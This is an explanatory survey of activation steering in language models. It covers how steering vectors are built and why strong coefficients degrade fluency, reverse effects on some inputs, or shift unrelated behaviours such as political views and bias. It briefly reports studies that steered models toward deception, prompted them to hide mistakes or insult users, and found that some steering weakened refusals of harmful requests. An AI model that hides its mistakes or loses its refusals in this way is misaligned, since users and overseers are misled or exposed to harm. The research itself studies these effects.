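# Why adding a vector to a language model's activations can backfire at high strength or change unrelated behaviour

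## How steering works and what it is expected to do

Activation steering is a technique for changing what a language model does while it runs. A researcher picks a vector that stands for some concept or behaviour, such as flattery or weddings, and adds it to the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally on its way to the next word. The weights and the prompt stay the same. Steering takes little compute, works surprisingly often, and has a strength set by a single number. Past some strength, the model may show less of the behaviour, its text becomes incoherent, and behaviours that nobody meant to change also shift. The reasons people expected otherwise are easier to understand with a rough idea of how words are produced by a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models.

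### One token through a transformer

The model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each one in a table. In an example from *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), the token "cat" might be number 1777 in the vocabulary and have a vector that begins with 0.41. Each vector has 4,096 entries in Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model from Meta that much of the early steering research used. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) gives the length as 5,120 for Qwen3.5-27B, a newer open model.

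That list is the starting value of the residual stream at the position of "cat". Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a running sum: the original token vector plus the output of every layer so far. Llama 2 7B Chat has 32 layers and Qwen3.5-27B has 64. Each layer holds an attention block and then a feed-forward block, usually called the MLP, and each block takes in a copy of the stream, computes something, and adds the result back. With h for the stream and LN for layer normalization, one layer does this:

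h ← h + attention(LN(h))

h ← h + MLP(LN(h))

Layer normalization rescales the copy to a standard size before the block processes it. Llama and Qwen use a variant called RMSNorm, which divides h by the square root of the average of its squared entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned constant. The block's input therefore depends on the direction of h but hardly at all on its norm (length). The stream itself is not rescaled.

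Attention is the only part of the model that moves information between positions. At "cat", each attention head compares the current position with itself and the earlier ones, gives each a weight, and copies in a weighted mix of information from them. The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes the result through a non-linear function (a simple one sets every negative number to zero), and multiplies by a second matrix to restore the original size.

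After the last layer comes one more layer normalization, and then a final matrix turns the vector into scores, one for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the scores s into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(s(i)) / Σ exp(s(j))

Three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Adding the same amount to all three scores leaves these probabilities unchanged, and no token can gain probability unless others lose it. The model then picks a token, perhaps "sleeps", appends it to the text and repeats the process.

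### The intervention

Steering changes one line of this. At a chosen layer, the researcher replaces the residual stream h with

h ← h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α is the coefficient, the number that sets how much of v to add. This is how Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write it, and the rest of the literature differs mostly in the letters. An α of zero gives back the ordinary model, and a negative α pushes away from the concept.

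The residual stream is a running sum, so anything added at one layer stays there until a later layer removes it, as Elhage and colleagues point out. The added vector is therefore part of the input to every later block, and attention can carry its effects to later positions.

The researcher has to choose a layer and a set of token positions. Most people choose a layer near the middle. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), for example, describes adding the vector at layer 40 at every position, which leaves half the network for the vector to act on. The model always outputs its top-scoring token, so any difference between two runs comes from α alone, and a run with α = 0 is the control. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) tested vectors from layer 13 of the 7B model at other layers in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, and found that the effect dropped steeply around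 layer 17. They suggest that the model has already used the relevant information by then. They add the vector at every position after the user's prompt, while some earlier work changed only the beginning of the prompt.

The same coefficient can mean a small push in one paper and a large one in another, because papers scale their steering vectors differently. A more comparable measure is relative strength, the length of the added vector divided by the length of the activation. If the activation at some position has norm 40, a steering vector of norm 5 with α = 4 adds a push of length 20, as does a vector of norm 1 with α = 20, so the relative strength is 0.5 in both cases. *From Behavior to Mechanism* uses a vector of length one. Panickssery and colleagues scaled the vectors for their different behaviours to a common size but kept the differences between layers, even though the norm of the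 residual stream generally grows as it passes through the network. The method in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) sets the push as a fraction of each token's own norm, which fixes the relative strength directly.

### Where the vectors come from

The simplest way to make a steering vector uses two prompts. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran a model on the word "Love" and again on the word "Hate", recorded the activations at one layer, and subtracted the second set from the first. When they added the difference while the model continued the phrase "I hate you because", the continuation turned into a declaration of love. They also made a wedding vector this way for GPT-2-XL, a small model from 2019. At the best layer, more than 90% of completions contained wedding words, compared with about 2%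 without steering. Earlier researchers had found steering vectors by optimization, which required a separate search for each vector, while this method needed only two short runs of the model.

A single pair of prompts is noisy, though, since "Love" and "Hate" differ in more than sentiment. Panickssery and colleagues averaged over hundreds of pairs, and their paper, which later work often cites as Rimsky et al. (2024), made the difference of means the standard method:

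v = (average activation on examples with the concept) − (average activation on examples without it)

Braun gives an example for short-sightedness about rewards. A question offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week, with the options marked A and B. The model runs on it twice, once with the letter of the impatient answer filled in and once with the letter of the patient one, and Braun records the residual stream at layer 13 at that letter each time. Braun then subtracts the patient activations from the impatient ones and averages the differences over 250 such questions to get the vector. The subtraction cancels whatever the two runs share. Adding the vector on a new question should raise the score of the impatient answer. However, any other consistent difference between the two sets of runs also remains in the vector, and *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists length, syntax and answer format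 among the common ones.

The other common source is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that a researcher trains to rebuild the first model's activations from a few active components. Its encoder turns an activation into a very long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder holds one fixed direction d for each entry in the list and adds the directions up again:

h ≈ b + Σ f(i) d(i)

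where f(i) is how active entry i is and b is a constant. Each entry is a feature, and its direction can serve as a steering vector. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. The largest had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. Nobody tells the autoencoder which concepts to look for, so researchers have to work out afterwards what a feature stands for, mainly by reading the texts that activate it most.

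In one example from the Qwen Team, a model answered an English prompt with stray Chinese mixed in. The team ranked the features by how active they were on that answer, found one for Chinese text near the top, and suppressed it with a negative α in the formula above. The Chinese went away. This is a single case picked to illustrate the method, so it is weak evidence of how often the method works.

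The best-known example uses clamping, a close relative of steering that holds a feature at a set value. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that when the researchers clamped a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its highest natural value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic put a version online for a day, and Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that when a user asked how to spend ten dollars, the model suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Clamping adds a different amount at each token, depending on how active the feature already was, whereas steering adds the same vector every time. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods, found clamping worse than plain addition on average.

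### The linear expectation

Behind all of this sits the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network represents a concept as a direction in its activation space. In the version that matters for steering, how far an activation extends along the direction is how strongly the concept is present. Let u be the steering vector scaled to length one. Any activation then splits into two parts,

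h = c u + r

where c is the amount of the concept and r is everything at right angles to it. Adding αv changes c to c + α‖v‖, where ‖v‖ is the norm of v, and leaves r exactly as it was. Hence the expectation: a larger coefficient should give more of the concept and leave the rest alone. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026), which argues against this picture, describes steering in the ideal case as "stable and lossless".

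The arithmetic is beyond dispute, but it only covers the layer where the vector goes in. Between that layer and the output lie more layer normalizations, attention blocks, MLPs and a softmax, none of them linear, and the model never trained on activations with a foreign vector added. Turner and colleagues were themselves surprised that it worked. Whether behaviour follows the arithmetic is something one has to measure, and it is really three separate claims, since a vector can pass on one and fail on another:

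- The effect grows with α.
- Other behaviours stay put.
- Two vectors add up.

A response curve shows whether the effect grows with α by plotting a measured quantity, such as the share of flattering answers, against the coefficient. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports curves that are close to straight for coefficients between −1 and 1 and then flatten into an S shape. It explains this shape by proposing that steering shifts the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), in proportion to the coefficient. Starting from a probability of 50%, three successive one-unit increases in the log-odds raise the probability to 73%, 88% and 95%, so each increase adds less than the one before. This flattening is compatible with the claim that the effect grows with α. A non-monotonic curve, which changes direction, for example by rising and then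 falling, would contradict the claim.

A common measure of steerability, used in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026), is the slope of the best-fit straight line through the response curve. The curve's vertical axis is the score of the wanted answer minus the score of the unwanted one. If the curve rises and then falls symmetrically, the slope is about zero, the same as for a vector that has no effect.

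Expecting steering to leave other behaviours unchanged assumes that the directions for different concepts are at right angles. A change in a behaviour the vector was not meant to change is an off-target effect, and some off-target effects seem hard to avoid on geometric grounds alone. The residual stream has at most some tens of thousands of dimensions, and it can't have more mutually perpendicular directions than that. The largest autoencoder that Templeton and colleagues trained has 34 million features. About 65% of them never fired on a sample of ten million tokens, but that still leaves around 12 million, far more than the number of dimensions. Their working assumption is that models use directions that are almost perpendicular. A small push along one such direction moves the activation very little along another, but this unintended movement grows in proportion to α. If two directions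 have a cosine of 0.05, a push of length 20 along one moves the activation by 1 along the other.

The abstract of the paper's first version, from 2023, claimed that steering gives control while preserving performance on off-target tasks. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) weakened this slightly to "sometimes preserving" in *Activation Addition*, a revised version of the same paper.

If two vectors add up, then h + αv + βw, where w is a second steering vector and β its coefficient, gives both effects, each about as large as it would be alone. Turner and colleagues illustrate this hope with a model that has learned to imitate eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians but has never seen eloquent mathematics. Prompting might not get the model to produce it, but activating both abilities internally might. The claim that vectors add up doesn't follow from the other two claims. Each vector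 could work perfectly by itself and still interfere with the other, for instance because some later block responds to their sum in a way that it doesn't respond to either alone.

All three claims fail in practice, though they often hold at small coefficients. Taimeskhanov and colleagues find that as α grows, the probabilities of most tokens rise to a peak and then fall, including those of most tokens that belong to the target concept. Panickssery and colleagues had to limit their multipliers because larger ones degraded the text, and *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) cites several later papers that found steering fragile and very sensitive to the chosen strength. Braun recounts an earlier finding that steering a model towards positive sentiment also made it refuse fewer harmful requests. Vectors that work well alone can weaken or distort each other when added together.

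## What happens to behaviour and fluency as the coefficient grows

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) ran the broadest test of whether the effect grows with α. They steered Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, towards 50 behaviours, including stock characters such as pirates, public figures such as Marie Curie, personality traits, formatting habits, and misaligned behaviours such as deception. For each behaviour, they computed a difference-of-means vector from 200 examples and added it at layer 15 with coefficients from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait, and separately for coherence (how fluent and logical the text is) and relevance to the question.

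The trait score rises at small coefficients, peaks at a low to moderate one and then falls. Coherence and relevance have no initial rise and fall steeply, coming close to zero at the largest coefficients. For most of the characters and traits, the trait score peaks early and trends downwards over the range as a whole. For a minority, mostly formatting habits, it keeps rising with stronger steering. Across all the trials, coherence averaged 49 under steering, compared with about 88 when Bas and Novak told a model in the prompt how to behave.

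The paper's results are less consistent on which behaviours steer best. In the coefficient sweep, the stock characters and formatting habits reach the highest peaks, while personality traits peak lower and decay sooner. But in the comparison with prompting, personality traits average 90.8 under steering and the stock characters only 67.1. The ranking seems to depend on how one picks or averages the coefficients, so the general shape of the curve is more reliable than the ranking.

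The best coefficient can also depend on how many examples the vector was made from. For a vegan persona, vectors made from few examples did best at low coefficients, while vectors made from many kept improving as the coefficient grew and broke down at a higher one. Bas and Novak attribute this to the stability that comes with more data. But they also report that the average difference between positive and negative activations shrinks as examples are added, so the same α may simply have changed the activations less.

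### Sweeps on newer models

Raising the coefficient by only a few units can make a model's text incoherent. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3.5-27B at its first 16 layers at once and had GPT-4o-mini score the coherence of 313 answers, with a pass mark of 50 out of 100. All 313 passed at a coefficient of 1, 63 passed at 3, and only 4 passed at 5. The mean score fell from 94 to 26 to 4, and some of the worst outputs were nearly empty or just repeated a formatting marker. A coefficient of 3 applied at 16 layers probably disturbs the model much more than a 3 at a single layer, so these results are of little help in choosing a safe coefficient for other setups.

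Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, got much better results with larger models and careful tuning. They gave Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B a system prompt (instructions that come before a conversation) to hide mistakes, be cold, or insult people, then tried to reverse the behaviour by steering. They scaled each vector so that α = 1 moves an activation by the average gap between good and bad examples, and tested whole-number coefficients from 1 to 5. A third model, gpt-oss-120B, scored the trait and the coherence. The table gives the best setting for each trait that kept coherence at 90% or more of its normal level.

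| Trait | Model | Layer | α | Trait score, hostile prompt only | Trait score with steering | Coherence with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Llama | 26 | 4 | 24 | 75 | 89 |
| Compassion | Llama | 29 | 2 | 25 | 78 | 87 |
| Non-toxicity | Llama | 26 | 3 | 20 | 85 | 91 |
| Honesty | Qwen | 32 | 5 | 31 | 80 | 93 |
| Compassion | Qwen | 32 | 3 | 20 | 71 | 95 |
| Non-toxicity | Qwen | 32 | 3 | 21 | 86 | 92 |

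These are large gains with little apparent harm, but performance dropped sharply when the layer or the coefficient changed slightly. For honesty on Qwen, the best coefficient was the largest one tested, so this sweep doesn't show whether, or where, the score would start to fall at higher coefficients. The choice of token positions matters about as much as α. Adding the vector at every token, including the prompt, gave the honesty score of 75 on Llama. The same vector at the same strength gave only 38 when Herbster and colleagues added it to the response alone.

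Coherence scores can miss a good deal of damage, because an answer can be grammatical and well organised but still much worse. Herbster and colleagues also ran AlpacaEval, in which a judge compares the steered model's answers to ordinary requests with the unsteered model's. A win rate of 0.5 means no loss. With the non-toxicity vector on Llama, the win rate was already 0.37 at α = 1, and it fell to 0.06 at α = 3 and 0.01 at α = 4. Yet the table shows a coherence of 91 for that vector at α = 3. The two measurements aren't strictly comparable, because they used different layers (29 for the win rate, 26 for the table) and different kinds of prompt.

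Steering can also make replies longer and more repetitive. Under compassion steering, Llama's replies grew from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 once α reached 4, though Qwen's did not get longer. Tuning α on single replies would miss problems that develop over a conversation. Even at the chosen coefficient of 2, coherence declined over ten turns, and the share of four-word sequences that repeated within a single reply rose from about 4% to about 18%.

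### Four findings under one name

Researchers describe several different results as non-monotonic, and an explanation that works for one may be no help with another.

- **The probability of one token rises and falls.** This is what Taimeskhanov and colleagues found for most tokens. It doesn't have to mean that the concept is fading. With a wedding vector, "wedding" could lose probability because "bride" is gaining it faster, in a text that is more about weddings than ever. A later section takes up the theory.
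- **A judged trait rises and falls.** Bas and Novak's curves are of this type. The score belongs to a whole answer, and it depends on the judge as well as on the model.
- **One behaviour gives way to another.** A stronger push may produce something new in place of the old behaviour. A curve for the old behaviour then falls even though the vector is having more effect than before. The experiments on injected concepts at the end of this section are an example.
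- **Some inputs respond in reverse.** The vector moves these the wrong way from the start, so a larger coefficient makes matters worse. Each such curve may be perfectly monotonic and just slope downwards.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested 40 sets of multiple-choice questions on Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. For each question, they computed steerability, the slope of the response curve, using seven coefficients between −1.5 and 1.5. In several of the datasets, nearly half of the questions had a negative slope, meaning that adding the vector made the wanted answer less likely.

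Averaging over all the questions would have hidden this. For datasets where steering worked poorly overall, such as the one on short-sightedness about rewards, the slopes often formed two clusters, one of which was sometimes negative. The answer format was partly responsible. The model was easier to steer when the wanted answer was, say, B rather than A, even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters when they made the vectors. This bias accounted for much of the variation between questions in some datasets, but in others most of the variation remained unexplained.

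Later work found the same thing with vectors made in other ways. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) compared several types of training prompt, using 250 examples to make each vector and 500 to test it. Depending on the type of prompt, 29% to 43% of the test examples moved in the wrong direction. In the six least steerable datasets, about half did. Braun has since looked for the causes in the geometry of the activations, work covered in the later section on vectors that carry more than one concept.

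Reverse responses could even make the average rise and then fall when no single input does. Suppose that half of the inputs gain 2 points by α = 1 and then stay there, while the other half lose 0.5 points for every unit of α. The average peaks at 0.75 at α = 1, then falls to 0.5 at α = 2 and zero at α = 4. Nobody has shown that this explains the published curves, but an average alone can't rule it out.

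### Does the trait fall, or only the score?

A trait score may fall because the text has become incoherent. A judge scoring how much a page of gibberish sounds like a pirate would probably give it a low score, even if the vector's pull towards pirate speech kept growing.

The measured rate of a trait can peak and then fall even if the trait itself keeps rising, because answers become less coherent at high coefficients. For example, suppose a vector puts its trait into 10% of answers at a coefficient of 1, 60% at 3 and 100% at 5, and the judge gives no credit to incoherent text. Using the coherence figures from Cao and colleagues, and assuming coherence and the trait are independent, the measured rates would be 10%, 12% and about 1%.

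Bas and Novak's data can't rule this out. They asked for each score in a separate call, which keeps the judge from copying its coherence score into the trait score, but the judge still had to score the trait in broken text. They also dropped answers for which the judge refused or put too little probability on any number, so the averages at high coefficients may rest on fewer answers. The formatting habits that kept improving fit this explanation well, since double spacing is visible even in complete nonsense. Capital letters fit it less well, because they are also visible in nonsense, yet steering often did worse on capitals than a plain instruction.

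Herbster and colleagues checked their judge more thoroughly. They measured how likely the first 50 tokens of each steered reply were under the unsteered model with a benign system prompt. For compassion on Llama, the likelihood was highest near the coefficient they had chosen, which agrees with the judge's scores. They also used a separate text-embedding model to compare the meaning of steered replies with that of well-behaved ones. The similarity was greatest at about the same layers that the judge scored highest. In a third check, the judge picked the better of two replies instead of scoring them, and this ranked the coefficients in much the same order.

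This is decent evidence that the best settings are better than the others, but it doesn't show what happens to compassion past the peak. Garbled text has low probability under the unsteered model and differs from a good reply whether or not it still expresses compassion, and in the pairwise comparison the judge had to weigh compassion and coherence together.

In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Morise (2026) prompted Llama 3.1 8B to write one question about a debate topic and steered it towards one of seven question types, such as causes, consequences or alternatives. The steering vectors were combinations of sparse-autoencoder features, added at layer 16. Qwen3.6-27B classified each output by the type it matched best, with instructions to ignore grammar, fluency and even whether the text was a question. It scored fluency and form separately, with a single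 mark from 0 to 5.

For all seven types, the share of outputs of the intended type rose with the coefficient, while the fluency score fell. The highest share was above 90% for four types and between about 60% and 70% for the other three. So when the judge ignores fluency, the trait can keep rising as the text gets worse, as the dull explanation predicts. The comparison is weaker because type of question is a much simpler property than a persona, and because the judge always had to choose one of the seven types. If it chose randomly when given gibberish, the gibberish would score around 14%, and enough of it would lower even this curve.

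Morise repeated the test on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. At layer 31, each of the seven types reached a share of at least 80% at some setting where the fluency score was still 4.9 or higher. In such a case, the trait nearly reaches its maximum before the text gets worse, and there is a wide range of usable coefficients. The coefficients ran from −180 to 300 because the Gemma autoencoder scales its activations differently.

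A judge's reaction to bad prose can't explain results that don't involve a judge. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found a rise and fall in token probabilities, which they read directly from the model. Tan and colleagues used the scores of two answer tokens to show that steering has the reverse effect on some inputs. But Tan and colleagues only tested coefficients up to 1.5, so their results provide little evidence about very strong steering.

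The way the judge scores broken text probably accounts for a good part of the fall in curves like Bas and Novak's, though nobody has measured how much. A better test would plot the trait score at each coefficient for the coherent answers alone. This is difficult at the highest coefficients, where few answers are coherent (4 out of 313 for Cao and colleagues) and those few may be unusual. Someone who only wants usable text can ignore the question, since the output is worthless either way. But it matters for the explanations in later sections, because a concept that has stopped growing needs a different explanation from a model that can no longer write.

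### How a coherence threshold hides the fall

Many papers never show the falling part of the curve. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) steered two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, towards 36 writing styles, including rhyme, formal tone and emojis. For each style, they tried layers 16 and 20 with coefficients from 1 to 5 and kept the combination with the highest trait score among those with an average coherence of at least 75. They then searched around that coefficient in steps of 0.1, using the same rule. They stopped searching if any combination reached a trait score of 90 while meeting the coherence threshold.

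This is a sensible way to choose a setting. Herbster and colleagues do much the same with their 90% rule, and Morise connects points on the response curves only where fluency is above 4. But this method gives only one point per style, from the part of the curve where the text is still coherent. Readers comparing such results can see which styles work, but not whether any would get worse with a larger coefficient.

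The threshold also makes a low score ambiguous, because the vector could be unable to produce the style or could produce it only at coefficients that the threshold excludes. The two models seem to differ here, since with tuned settings Qwen had more incoherent outputs and Llama had more styles that hardly showed up. An average coherence of 75 can also include an incoherent answer. The first search used five questions per setting, and four answers with a coherence of 90 plus one with a coherence of 15 average exactly 75.

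### Noticing an injected concept

Adding a vector may produce some behaviours only within a middle range of strengths. One possible example is a model's ability to notice that a vector has been added to its activations. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first published online in 2025) tested this by adding vectors for known concepts to Anthropic's Claude models. The prompt told the model that a "thought" might have been put into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. To get a vector for a word, Lindsey took the activations on the prompt "Tell me about" followed by that word, and subtracted the average for other words.

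The 2025 version of *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* found that Claude Opus 4.1, one of the strongest models of the time, detected and correctly named the injected concept on about 20% of trials at the best layer, roughly two thirds of the way through the network. Strengths of 2 and 4 worked best, with some variation between concepts. In 100 trials with no vector added, the production models never claimed to notice anything. Weaker injections often went undetected. VentureBeat reported that at high strengths the models suffered what the researchers called "brain damage" and became consumed by the concept.

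As strength increases, the model mentions the concept more often, as the linear picture would suggest, but this replaces noticing the concept as something foreign. To notice it, the model has to detect the concept before it starts talking about it and stay coherent enough to answer the question. Whether the response curve has a peak therefore depends on which of the two behaviours one counts. The vector's direction also matters. The model noticed random vectors only once they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and even then in only 9 of 100 trials.

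Hahami, Jain and Sinha (2025), in *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*, used Anthropic's procedure on Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, and got the same 20% rate. Its meaning is more contested. *Introspection or entropy*, a re-examination with open models, found that injecting a concept also raises the score of "yes" on questions such as whether the Earth is flat. If so, the model could succeed at middle strengths without noticing the injection. A weak injection wouldn't change the answer to "yes", a moderate one would change it and also supply the concept's word, and a strong one would wreck the reply.

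Lindsey had tested whether injection generally biases Claude towards yes by injecting the same vectors during unrelated questions that the model normally answers with no. The rate of yes answers didn't go up, and at high enough strengths the replies became incoherent. A general bias towards yes is therefore an unlikely explanation for the Claude result. It could still explain the results for the open models, and matching the 20% rate doesn't rule it out.

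## Changes in untargeted behaviours and interference between vectors

A coefficient low enough to keep the text fluent can still shift behaviours that nobody meant to change. Much of the evidence comes from multiple-choice tests, where researchers can count the answers that changed.

### Anthropic's study of 29 features

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early attempt to measure changes in untargeted behaviours, a few months after the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration. The researchers picked 29 sparse-autoencoder features of Claude 3 Sonnet, mostly related to social bias or politics. They added each feature's direction to the residual stream with a "steering factor" between −20 and 20, and gave the steered model five tests. MMLU tests knowledge with exam questions from many subjects, and PubMedQA tests knowledge of medical research. BBQ measures nine kinds of social bias,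 and the last two tests asked for opinions on abortion and immigration.

Scores on MMLU, a knowledge test, held up at steering factors between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. All 29 features shared this "sweet spot", which surprised the researchers. The features may appear to agree partly because the researchers plotted scores at only nine steering factors. If these were evenly spaced, they would be 5 apart, so the true limit could be anywhere from 5 to 10 in either direction and could differ between features.

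A model's answers can change even when its knowledge scores stay steady. Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*, had a model complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and" while steering with a feature labelled gender bias awareness. Without steering, the model gave six completions, some with "he" and some with "she". At a steering factor of 5, it gave one completion with "she", followed by an explanation that nursing has historically been female-dominated. At 12, it produced a greeting and text about primary school teachers. The output at 5 is fluent and sensible, but it has already shifted from completing the sentence towards discussing gender.

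Raising this feature's factor from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. The off-target effect was larger than the effect on gender bias, even though the feature doesn't necessarily fire on texts about age. Both scores rose although a feature for awareness of bias might be expected to make the model less biased. Anthropic points out that the labels describe the texts that activate a feature, and adding its direction may not have a matching effect on the output.

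In the best-known result, from the political questions, a feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points, as intended, but also raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points. The immigration feature changed the immigration answers by only 3.9 points. That comparison is a little unfair because, according to the appendix, the immigration feature fires for the narrower idea that foreigners take jobs from native workers, and many questions about immigration may have nothing to do with jobs. But this doesn't explain why the anti-abortion feature raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points.

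Steering with a feature for political neutrality raised anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50%, which is probably not a side effect, since a neutral model should score about 50%. Other features had beneficial side effects. A feature for presenting multiple perspectives cut the age bias score by 17% and the disability bias score by 7% without lowering the model's accuracy on BBQ. A similar feature for impartiality reduced all nine kinds of bias but slightly lowered accuracy.

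The researchers acknowledged the study's limits. They tested 29 features out of millions, and used only multiple-choice questions, which cover a narrow part of what a model does. They estimated answer probabilities from ten samples per question. At a true rate of 50%, that gives a standard error of about 16 points for a single question. Averaging over many questions reduces the error, but the curves still fluctuate around zero. The researchers also steered the whole prompt, so a feature could have changed how the model read a question as well as how it answered. The study reports no control vector (one of the same length with no intended meaning), so it is unclear how much any vector of that length would have changed the answers.

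### Prompts have side effects too

Off-target effects also occur without steering. In a smaller experiment, Durmus and colleagues gave the model a view on abortion or immigration through the prompt, rather than by changing its activations. They then asked it about both topics.

| Change in the prompt | Anti-abortion answers | Anti-immigration answers |
|---|---|---|
| Generally for abortion rights → generally against | 12.8% → 83.0% | 16.3% → 51.5% |
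| Strongly for abortion rights → strongly against | 13.1% → 68.1% | 40.9% → 48.5% |
| Generally for immigration → cautious about it | 29.6% → 51.9% | 4.3% → 51.9% |
| Strongly for immigration → strongly against | 38.7% → 51.0% | 6.4% → 55.2% |

With the moderate prompts, the other topic moved about half as far as the intended one. Steering with the anti-abortion feature looks no worse, at 43% (21.6 points against 50). With the strongly worded prompts, the figure was only 14% for abortion and 25% for immigration, which favours prompting. Anthropic calls the two methods comparable but stresses how limited the experiment was. Some results are also odd. For example, the prompt strongly supporting abortion rights produced far more anti-immigration answers than the mildly supportive one, which is hard to explain politically.

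The prompting result suggests a less alarming explanation for the 21.6 points. People who oppose abortion are more likely to want less immigration, at least in American politics, and a model trained on their writing would learn that correlation. When a prompt states one opinion, the model predicts the other. If the steering vector does something similar, part of the off-target effect comes from the learned correlation, and a cleaner vector wouldn't necessarily remove it.

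### Entanglement across methods and models

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, tested far more combinations, using 18 datasets and three small open models (Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B). The main targets were intrinsic hallucination (contradicting a given text), extrinsic hallucination (making unsupported claims), and two kinds of bias (choosing stereotyped answers and agreeing with toxic statements). After steering for one target, they measured all the other behaviours.

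Their word for off-target change is entanglement. With scores between 0 and 1, they define two quantities:

effectiveness = average over the target datasets of (steered − unsteered) / (1 − unsteered)

entanglement = √(average over all other datasets of (steered − unsteered)²)

Effectiveness is the share of the possible improvement that steering achieved. Entanglement is the typical size of the changes elsewhere. Because the changes are squared, improvements count as much as losses, and large changes get extra weight. A shift of 20 points on one dataset and none on three others gives an entanglement of 10 points, while 5 points on all four gives 5.

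The five methods differ in how they find a direction and in what they do with it:

- **CAA** adds a difference of means at one layer, as Panickssery and colleagues did.
- **PCA** adds the direction along which the example activations vary most.
- **LAT** finds a similar direction from randomly paired examples and adds it at several layers.
- **DIM** removes the difference-of-means direction from the activations.
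- **ACE** moves the activation's component along that direction to its average level on examples without the concept.

DIM and ACE don't add a fixed vector, since the change they make depends on the activation, but they show how much the results depend on the method. The standard procedure for all five methods discarded any setting that noticeably changed the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions, so the side effects below come from settings that look harmless on everyday requests.

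Whatever the target, the behaviours that changed most were social behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring certain brands or dragging out a conversation, and moral judgment and political views. Entanglement in these two groups was above 10 points on Llama and around 5 on the other two models. The worst single drop was 76%, in a social behaviour. An intervention that weakened the models' refusals also changed nearly every other behaviour.

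Reasoning scores barely changed, with entanglement below 2 points in every case. This makes the sweet spot in Anthropic's study less reassuring, because Anthropic defined it with knowledge tests. If reasoning and knowledge scores are among the last to change, a flat MMLU curve is weak evidence that a model's flattery or political views have stayed the same.

The side effects were also hard to predict from the target behaviour alone, because they varied with the model and the method used to make the vector. Steering against intrinsic hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Across models, hallucination steering produced political shifts as large as 28% to the left and 25% to the right. When Siu and colleagues steered Llama against extrinsic hallucination, PCA also reduced intrinsic hallucination, while CAA made it worse.

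The next table gives effectiveness divided by entanglement, so higher is better, and a negative number means that the target behaviour itself got worse.

| Method | Hallucination: Gemma | Hallucination: Llama | Hallucination: Qwen | Bias: Gemma | Bias: Llama | Bias: Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | 0.04 | 0.79 | 0.24 | −0.41 | 4.26 | −0.05 |
| PCA | −0.79 | 1.76 | 0.58 | 1.77 | 2.13 | 5.31 |
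| LAT | −0.31 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 7.05 | 1.42 | 8.37 |
| DIM | −0.66 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 5.22 | 5.61 | 6.88 |
| ACE | −0.96 | 0.33 | 1.20 | 2.00 | 4.19 | 2.15 |

For hallucination, only two of the fifteen combinations have a ratio above 1, and four of the five methods made Gemma hallucinate more. The ratios for bias are much higher, but largely because of how the ratio is calculated. Suppose a model answers 90% of the bias questions well and steering raises this to 92%. Steering has closed a fifth of the gap to 100%, so its effectiveness is 20%. If the model's other scores also drift by 2 points, the ratio is 10, even though the bias score moved no further than the others. Siu and colleagues found that the effectiveness of bias steering always stayed below 20%, and they suggest that the high starting scores are one reason.

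Stronger settings increased entanglement, which often more than doubled when the most effective setting was chosen without the filter on next-token probabilities. Steering only on prompts whose activations resemble the target topic recovered much of the loss. It failed for bias, because the bias questions look too much like ordinary requests and the steering was repeatedly applied to the wrong prompts. The same method also left Llama far more biased and worse at moral questions when the target was intrinsic hallucination.

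The models tested were small, and Siu and colleagues generated only 64 tokens per answer, so they would miss any effect that builds up over a longer reply. The pattern did hold across three sizes of Qwen, from 1.5B to 7B. Siu and colleagues suggest one possible cause, that models represent many concepts with overlapping directions, but they say their data can't establish it.

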